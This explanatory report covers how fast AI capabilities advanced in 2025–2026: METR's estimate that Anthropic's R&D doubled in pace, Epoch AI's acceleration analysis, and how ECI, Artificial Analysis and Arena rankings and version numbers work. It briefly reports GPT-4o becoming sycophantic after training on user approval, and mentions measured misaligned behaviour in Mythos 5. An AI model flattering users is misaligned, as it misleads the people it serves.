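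Writing code faster speeds up research only as far as the other work allows. The Next Web reported that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company described as a case of Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time on other work + share of time on coding ÷ coding speed-up)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now code 45 times faster, they would finish projects about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 45) = 1.96). Even with instant coding, they would finish projects only twice as fast.

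A discussion on the forum LessWrong of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa took the argument further. If half the work is coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then code output can at most double. Anthropic reports a far larger increase, so its engineers must be writing much more code for each hour of other work. For instance, they may be testing many more ideas without having good ones more often. In that case, the additional code is worth less on average than the code they used to write by hand.

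Anthropic's second measure, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is an index of how far AI has automated research and development as a whole. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and Slack messages from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

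By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and about 26% in August. In August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously. The rise is steep enough to take seriously, but the level is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models as investigator and judge. The July task list may also fit other months less well, since people change what they work on as the tools improve. A lab could also hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing them any sooner.

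Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them, a question that bears more directly on speed but is harder to answer reliably. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey in May and judged that its results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* added that staff may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, in which case their output rises by more than their useful work.

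### Whether models are improving faster

More frequent releases can make progress look faster when it isn't. Suppose the best model inside a lab improves steadily by 12 points a year. If the lab releases its best model once a year, the public model falls 12 points behind before each new release closes the gap, and is 6 points behind on average. If the lab releases monthly, the gap reaches only 1 point and averages half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the average public score by 5.5 points, and a chart of public models bends upward even though research continues at the same speed.

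OpenAI's main models show that a lab can release more often without improving its models much faster. Their ECI scores rose by about 11.5 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. GPT-5.1, released between those last two, scored slightly below GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used daily interpolation to correct for this effect. The method draws a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and reads off a value for every day. In the example above, it gives 12 points a year under either schedule. It also gives every day equal weight, so a month with five releases doesn't count for more than a month with one. But it can't correct for a lab that starts releasing finished models sooner, which would raise public scores once without any change in the speed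 of research.

Epoch AI examined four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted later results, then added another data point and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which used daily interpolation, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

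All of the four measures except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In Epoch AI's later data, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI, and the best other models gained 6. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted the individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact rate.

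Reasoning models may not be the whole cause, because labs made several changes within a few months. They increased reinforcement learning, let models use more compute when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The WeirdML result fits an explanation based on training, because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not concentrated on those conditions in reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

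The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to grade. Labs can also extend training most easily between releases when the tasks can be checked automatically, which may partly explain both the faster progress on these tasks and the more frequent versions.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speed-up on the ECI to April 2024 and a smaller one in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Both speed-ups came before the frequent point versions of late 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's results therefore support an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but they do not show that progress sped up again when releases became more frequent.

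### METR's estimate for Anthropic

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already includes a year of reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration.

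The public case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

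The data also include models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Epoch AI's public ECI scores give a similar result. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Opus 5, released in late July, scored slightly below Fable 5. Extending the second period to that date lowers the ratio to about 1.5, so a few weeks without a new record can noticeably change the result.

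METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens Todd's explanation for Mythos, at least as an account of the whole trend, because METR could see Anthropic's internal compute data and Todd could not. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of the 0.9 increase means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might soon do so.

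Readers cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlighted METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

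Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, but its public wording was more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

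## How the top place on rankings changes hands

A model loses the top place on a ranking when another released model scores higher. Most claims about the strongest model are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, or Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. These rankings measure different things and often order models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the OpenAI model two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind.

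### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A plain average of benchmark scores works badly over several years. The best models get close to 100% on old tests, and few models have taken all the same ones. The ECI handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

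expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability score, called its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as models get more capable. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from results on more than 50 benchmarks.

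ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty well, but its scores give little information about models far above or below it.

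Epoch AI scores models in arbitrary units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing every other model relative to them. It publishes a 90% credible interval with each score, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

Epoch AI warns that new results can change the score of a model that hasn't itself changed, because the calculation covers all models at once. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. By October 23, 2026, their scores had risen to 169 and 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Such shifts often move several models in the same direction, so they affect the order less than the scores.

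Some of the underlying results come from the labs, which may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI limits this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It cannot fully correct for labs training their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates its index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis calculates its index as a weighted average, which is easier to check by hand. Version 5 gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Nine tests cover these four areas, and each counts for 5% to 15% of the index. For example, the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15%, so a model that gains 10 points on it gains 1.5 points on the index.

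The company replaces tests when the leading models have nearly mastered them, and scores from different versions are not comparable. When version 4 came out in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50 because the new tests were harder. By early September, Fable 5.1 had raised the top score to 66.

Artificial Analysis had avoided changing its index during that summer's launches. On September 4, the day after GPT-6 Astra came out, it introduced version 4.2, explaining that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had mastered, and added two tests of professional work. Fable 5.1 stayed first and Astra second. The day before, Astra had tied with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61, but under the new version it led Sol by 4 points.

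Version 5 followed on October 27 and widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose weights people can download) from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that 60% of the index now used private questions or answers, up from 40% in version 4.2 and 20% before that. Labs can't train on questions they have never seen, so this should make the top place harder to game.

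A model's position on this index also depends on its reasoning effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort, the highest result when version 5 of the index appeared, but only 35 at low effort. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, scored 36 at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 cost about $10 per task at the setting that put it first, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task.

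### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that voters will prefer one model to the other:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

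In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took first place from Grok 4.1, with a rating of 1501 to Grok's 1483. With an 18-point lead, Gemini's expected share of votes against Grok was 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−18 ÷ 400)), or 52.6%.

Grok 4.1's lead lasted one day, but most users could not have told it apart from the model that overtook it after reading a handful of answers. It would take about 1,400 direct comparisons to be reasonably confident that a 52.6% share was not due to chance. Arena can reach that number quickly because it collects many votes and rates each model using its contests with all the others.

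Arena measures what people prefer, which can differ from what is correct or useful. Voters may like a confident tone or attractive formatting, and they don't always check the facts. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o to get thumbs-up ratings and the model became sycophantic.

Labs can also test models on Arena before release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many variants and could choose which results became public. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

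Choosing the highest of several ratings tends to overstate how good a model is, because every rating contains some luck. Suppose a lab tests 27 equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 8 points. On average, the highest rating will be about two standard errors, or 16 points, above the variants' true level, which is nearly the whole gap between Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could submit more models for testing. It also said it listed only publicly available models, and that testing helped developers find the versions people liked best. This reply addresses the problem of luck well, as long as Arena rates the chosen model again with fresh votes. It is less convincing on unequal access, because a lab that tests 27 variants learns much more about Arena's voters than a lab that tests one, and fresh votes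 don't remove that advantage.

The model ranked on a leaderboard may also differ from the one released to the public. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking for an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. The public version ranked far lower once Arena tested it.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI, counting from its release to the release of the next model with a higher score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 14, 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The three longest of those leads, held by o1 (98 days), o1-mini (96) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), all began in 2024. Among leads that began after early June 2025 and have since ended, GPT-5's was the longest, at 61 days.

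The sequence since GPT-5, worked out from the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data, is as follows.

| Leader | Released | ECI | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
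| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | Still first when the data end in June |

The six completed leads lasted 43 days on average. Six of the seven leading models came from OpenAI, and most of them overtook another OpenAI model, so the lab in first place changed only twice in more than eight months. Google held first place for 23 days, and Anthropic and xAI never held it.

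OpenAI's dominance depends partly on its more expensive "Pro" versions. Excluding the Pro versions, GPT-5 led for 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 led next, followed by Claude Opus 4.7, which led for a week in April 2026 before GPT-5.5 overtook it. Claude Fable 5 took first place on June 9. On this count, the leading lab changed five times between August 2025 and June 2026. The ranking without Pro versions is more useful to customers who can't justify their price.

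The late 2025 changes also looked different on each ranking. On Arena, Grok 4.1 and then Gemini 3 Pro took first place within two days. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 Pro and 23 days later lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, never led the ECI. Its score of 149.6 was slightly below that of GPT-5, which was by then over three months old.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. A software team could reasonably have chosen Opus 4.5 as the best model available. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by contrast, is meant to measure ability across many kinds of task, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialized model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field.

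### Leads within the margin of error

Claude Fable 5 never led in the data behind Epoch AI's study. It scored 161.00 on the ECI, and GPT-5.5 Pro already had 161.29. That 0.29-point difference corresponds to at most 1.5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 0.6 on WeirdML. The two models' credible intervals are almost identical, at 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5 and 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

The ECI showed the opposite order in mid-June. The news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had Fable 5 first with 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. According to the site, it was Anthropic's first lead on the index in over a year. A later recalculation probably reversed the order, since the study uses one set of estimates for all dates.

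Anthropic had come just as close to the lead on February 5, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4.6 scored 155.55 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 155.85. If Anthropic had scored a third of a point higher both times, it would have taken the lead twice in this period instead of not at all.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A rough version of that test requires a new leader to beat the old one by at least 3 points, about the distance from GPT-5.5 Pro's score to the bottom of its interval. Under this rule, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, Gemini 3 Pro for 107 and GPT-5.4 Pro for 49. The number of changes would fall from six to three, and the average lead would double from 43 days to 86.

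The 3-point rule is somewhat arbitrary and may be too strict. Some of the uncertainty concerns the scale as a whole, so two models with overlapping intervals can still differ. The rule also doesn't count steady progress in small steps, which can add up to a clear gain even when it is doubtful that any single step put a better model in front. GPT-5.2 Pro was only 1.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but it and the next two leaders together raised the top score by 4.5 points in under three months.

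### Why more releases mean shorter leads

Leads get shorter when labs release more often, even if none of them improves its models any faster. If four equally strong labs each release a model every 60 days, evenly spaced, a new model appears every 15 days. If each one is the best so far, each lead lasts 15 days. More generally:

average lead = one lab's release interval ÷ (number of labs × share of releases that take the lead)

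The real leads were longer because most new models didn't reach first place. In the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made 17 of the main releases counted earlier, plus GPT-5 Pro, which that count leaves out. That is one release every 14 days. Only six of these 18 models took the lead on the ECI, so leads lasted 43 days on average, three times the gap between releases.

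This suggests that leads could shrink further if labs released more models, or if a larger share of their releases were good enough to take first place. The second requires the labs to be close in ability. If one lab is far ahead, its rivals can release models every week without affecting its lead.

An average also hides the effect of timing. When several labs release in the same week, some leads last only days, and the last model released may then stay on top for a month. A lab that launches just before a rival can lose first place before most customers have tried its model, as xAI did with Grok 4.1.

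### The changes of autumn 2026

Labs released so many models in the fall of 2026 that the top model on the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index changed several times within about ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| September, after Astra's launch | GPT-6 Astra 166, Fable 5.1 164, GPT-5.6 Sol 162 | Fable 5.1 66, GPT-6 Astra 61, GPT-5.6 Sol 61 |
| October 23 (ECI) and 27 (index) | Opus 5.5 169, GPT-6 Astra 169, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, Gemini 4 Argon 166 | Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55, Gemini 4 Argon 50 |
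| October 28 | | Gemini 4 Carbon 59, Opus 5.5 58 |
| November | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top | Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second |

Fable 5.1 led the ECI for two days, from September 1 until Astra's release on September 3, according to Epoch AI's counting rule and the scores in Lee's analysis. Those scores also help explain why the two rankings differed on Astra. It set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. Astra will therefore do better against Fable 5.1 on a ranking that gives more weight to mathematics than on one that gives more weight to software engineering.

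The length of Astra's lead on the ECI is unclear because Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, and a month later both models had a rounded score of 169. If Opus 5.5 was ahead by a fraction of a point, Astra led for 19 days. If Astra was ahead, it had led for 50 days by October 23. GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind them, and Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google closer to the top than at any time since February.

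Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index for one day. Gemini 4 Carbon then overtook it with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google was then offering Carbon only to selected users, so under a strict definition of a release, Carbon did not yet hold the lead. Opus 5.5 was still the highest-scoring model available to everyone else.

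Carbon's one-point lead also depended on a small part of the formula. Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its index on how rarely a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Carbon guessed in 11% of such cases and Opus 5.5 in 50%, which gave Carbon an advantage of almost 2 points on the index (0.05 × 39 = 1.95). If this measure had been left out and its weight spread over the others, Opus 5.5 would have led by about a point. There are good reasons to reward a model for admitting ignorance, but the 5% weight is a judgment, and the creators of another ranking could choose a different one.

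Carbon led for at most 12 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first at its highest setting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, came second.

Other tests gave different results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They also found it poor at software engineering, one of the most common professional uses of these models.

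Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organization's own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

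## What a version number and a generation now mean

Each new whole number in OpenAI's early GPT series meant a new pretraining run with roughly 100 times as much compute as the last one, and users came to expect a large improvement with it. Version numbers stopped following this pattern in 2025. Since then, a 0.1 increase in a model's version number has brought anything from no measurable gain to almost six points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic gained with their latest whole numbers.

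### When the number followed the compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, or 68 times as many. For GPT-4.5, the team was "aiming for another 10x jump", according to OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, which is roughly a full version number, so a tenfold increase corresponds to half a number. The model's size also showed in its price, as OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times as much as for GPT-4o.

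If 100 times more compute earns one whole number, then:

number implied by compute = 4 + log₁₀(training compute ÷ GPT-4's training compute) ÷ 2

This rule gives 3.1 for GPT-3 and, using Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^26 operations, 4.6 for GPT-4.5, both close to the actual version numbers. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, gets only 4.25, lower than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but the true figure would have to be more than 30 times higher for the rule to give 5.

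Version numbers had already stopped following the order of release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5. The two models scored almost the same on the ECI, 137.5 and 137.6, so the lower version number did not mean a weaker model. It may have indicated the model family, since Epoch AI describes GPT-4.1 as a GPT-4-series model optimized for coding.

GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher than either of them. Its version number fit its results much better than it fit its training compute. The number also marked a change in the product, because ChatGPT now had a router that sent each request to either a faster model or one that reasoned for longer.

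### What a step of 0.1 is worth

The table below gives two sets of ECI scores for numbered GPT and Claude Opus models, from Epoch AI's data of June 2026 and September 1. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Each gain is the difference from the model in the row above, calculated before rounding to one decimal place.

| Model | June score | September score | Gain, June data | Gain, September data |
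|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) | 150.0 (fixed) | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.8 (147.2–156.2) | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 (151.2–160.3) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 (153.7–163.8) | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 (156.4–165.9) | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 149.6 (146.6–155.9) | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | | |
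| Opus 4.6 | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 156.3 (153.5–163.9) | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 158.3 (154.6–165.9) | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5 | | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | | 3.9 |

GPT-5.1 scored no better than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while Opus 4.6 scored five or six points higher than Opus 4.5. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. If that still held in February 2026, Opus 4.6 could handle tasks about twice as long as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4's gain is measured from GPT-5.2, and most of it had come a month earlier with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

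Many of these gains are smaller than the uncertainty. The June intervals are 9 to 11 points wide, and every model's interval overlaps with its predecessor's. The September intervals are narrower, but only GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have intervals that don't overlap with their predecessors'. Even Opus 5's interval overlaps slightly with Opus 4.8's.

Two models with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily equal. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that lets Epoch AI compare two models directly, which is a better way to judge whether they differ.

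New whole-number versions have not brought larger gains than the best point versions. Opus 5 scored 3.9 points above Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol in Lee's analysis. Both gains are smaller than Opus 4.6's and close to GPT-5.2's.

In OpenAI's Sol tier, the point version brought a larger capability gain than the new generation. GPT-6 Sol scored 1 point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, added another 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). But GPT-6 Sol also cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement that a capability score doesn't measure.

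Gains per version step look more regular over longer stretches. OpenAI's models gained an average of 1.8 ECI points per 0.1 increase in version number between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's gained 1.9 between Opus 4 and Opus 5. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since Anthropic skipped four of the version numbers in between. In Google's Flash tier, the same increase brought an average of only 0.8 points from Gemini 3 to 3.7.

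### Four meanings of "generation"

A generation may mean models that share the whole number in their version, come from the same base model, took a similar amount of compute to train, or have similar capabilities. The table gives the number of generations under each definition in four difficult cases. For capability, it counts the 24 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as one generation.

| Definition | Gemini 2.5 Pro's three dated versions | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
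|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same whole number | One | One | One | Two |
| Same base model | Unknown | One | Possibly three | Probably two |
| Similar training compute | Unknown | One | Unknown | Unknown |
| Similar capability | One | One | One | One |

One name can cover very different models. Google's three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by up to 2.8 points on the ECI. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 without changing its number, and its score rose by 4.3 points, about as much as OpenAI later gained with GPT-6 Astra. Some people, including an Epoch AI analyst interviewed by Transformer, called the update Claude 3.6 Sonnet to distinguish it from the original. In August 2026, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released an update to V4 Pro that scored 5.9 points higher, but added only a date to the model's name.

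A single version number can also cover different products from the start. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version built for quick replies, scored 143.6. That put Instant level with Claude Opus 4, which was almost a year older.

Gaps in the numbering can look like missing models. Google's largest models went from Gemini 3.1 to Gemini 4, while its main releases numbered 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 were all in the Flash tier. Gemini 3.2 to 3.4, Opus 4.2 to 4.4 and Grok 4.4 are among the numbers absent from the main releases in any tier.

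A bigger jump in version number does not reliably mean a bigger improvement. Gemini Flash gained 2.7 points from 3 to 3.5, lost 0.3 from 3.5 to 3.6, and gained 3.0 from 3.6 to 3.7.

Knowing the base model is more useful for technical questions, because some test results carry over between products that share one. Anthropic measured a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5, which has the same underlying model. Results don't carry over for behavior that Fable's extra safeguards change, such as how often it refuses computer security questions.

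Outsiders rarely know which models share a base, so they have to rely on clues such as the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data end. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5 a cutoff of May 2026, only about two months before its release. Anthropic must have trained the model on recent data, but it could have done so by continuing to train an older base model.

The evidence for a new base model is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Latent Space described it as OpenAI's first model from Stargate, the company's data-center project, and as "lightly looped". A looped model runs some of its layers more than once, and this change probably required a new pretraining run.

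This definition doesn't fit model tiers well. OpenAI presents Sol, Terra and Luna as three sizes of the same generation, but models of different sizes have different weights. If OpenAI pretrained each size separately, GPT-5.6 includes three generations by this definition.

Training compute would be a more objective measure if labs published it. Epoch AI's June data have no compute estimate for any GPT-5 point version, any Claude after 3.7 Sonnet, or any Gemini 2.5 or 3 model. Where estimates exist, the increases in compute often don't match the changes in name. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used only about 1.4 times the compute of Grok 3, although this estimate is speculative.

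Whole version numbers once matched capability, which is what most users care about, reasonably well. Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements both times. But if a new generation requires a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra still belongs to GPT-5's generation. Astra scored 16 points above GPT-5 soon after Astra's launch, and 19 points above it after Epoch AI updated the scores in October.

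No single threshold reproduces the version numbers the labs chose. Lowering the threshold to 4 points would just about separate Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would also make Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek's August update new generations.

Frequent point versions also make each whole-number release look like a smaller improvement. GPT-6 Astra was 16 points above GPT-5, but OpenAI had already delivered 12 of those points by the time it released GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who went straight from GPT-5 to Astra saw a gain two thirds as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while a customer who had installed every update saw only the last 4 points.

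OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless called the model "a new generation of intelligence", and some individual tests support that description better than the ECI does. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models learn unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

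### How version numbers work in other software

Many software developers follow a convention called semantic versioning, which uses three numbers, such as 2.4.1. They raise the first number when an update could break programs that rely on the old version, the middle number when they add features without breaking anything, and the last number when they fix bugs. A move from 2.4 to 2.5 therefore means that existing programs should keep working, while a move to 3.0 means that some may not. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, so removing one little-used function requires raising the first number, while adding a major feature may not.

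AI labs can't easily make the same promise. They can keep the format of requests stable, but developers also depend on what the model writes, and retraining can change that in ways the lab doesn't foresee. GPT-6.1 Sol was better overall than GPT-6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that it used about 10–30% more output tokens and did slightly worse on presentation in a test of professional work. On coding, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher at the "xhigh" effort setting than at the maximum. A developer who had tuned an application to GPT-6 Sol would have needed to test it again, even though the version number rose by only 0.1.

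Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model ID will stay the same. This resembles a rule of semantic versioning that developers must not alter a version after publishing it. The guarantee applies only to that exact ID and does not cover whether the next version will behave similarly.

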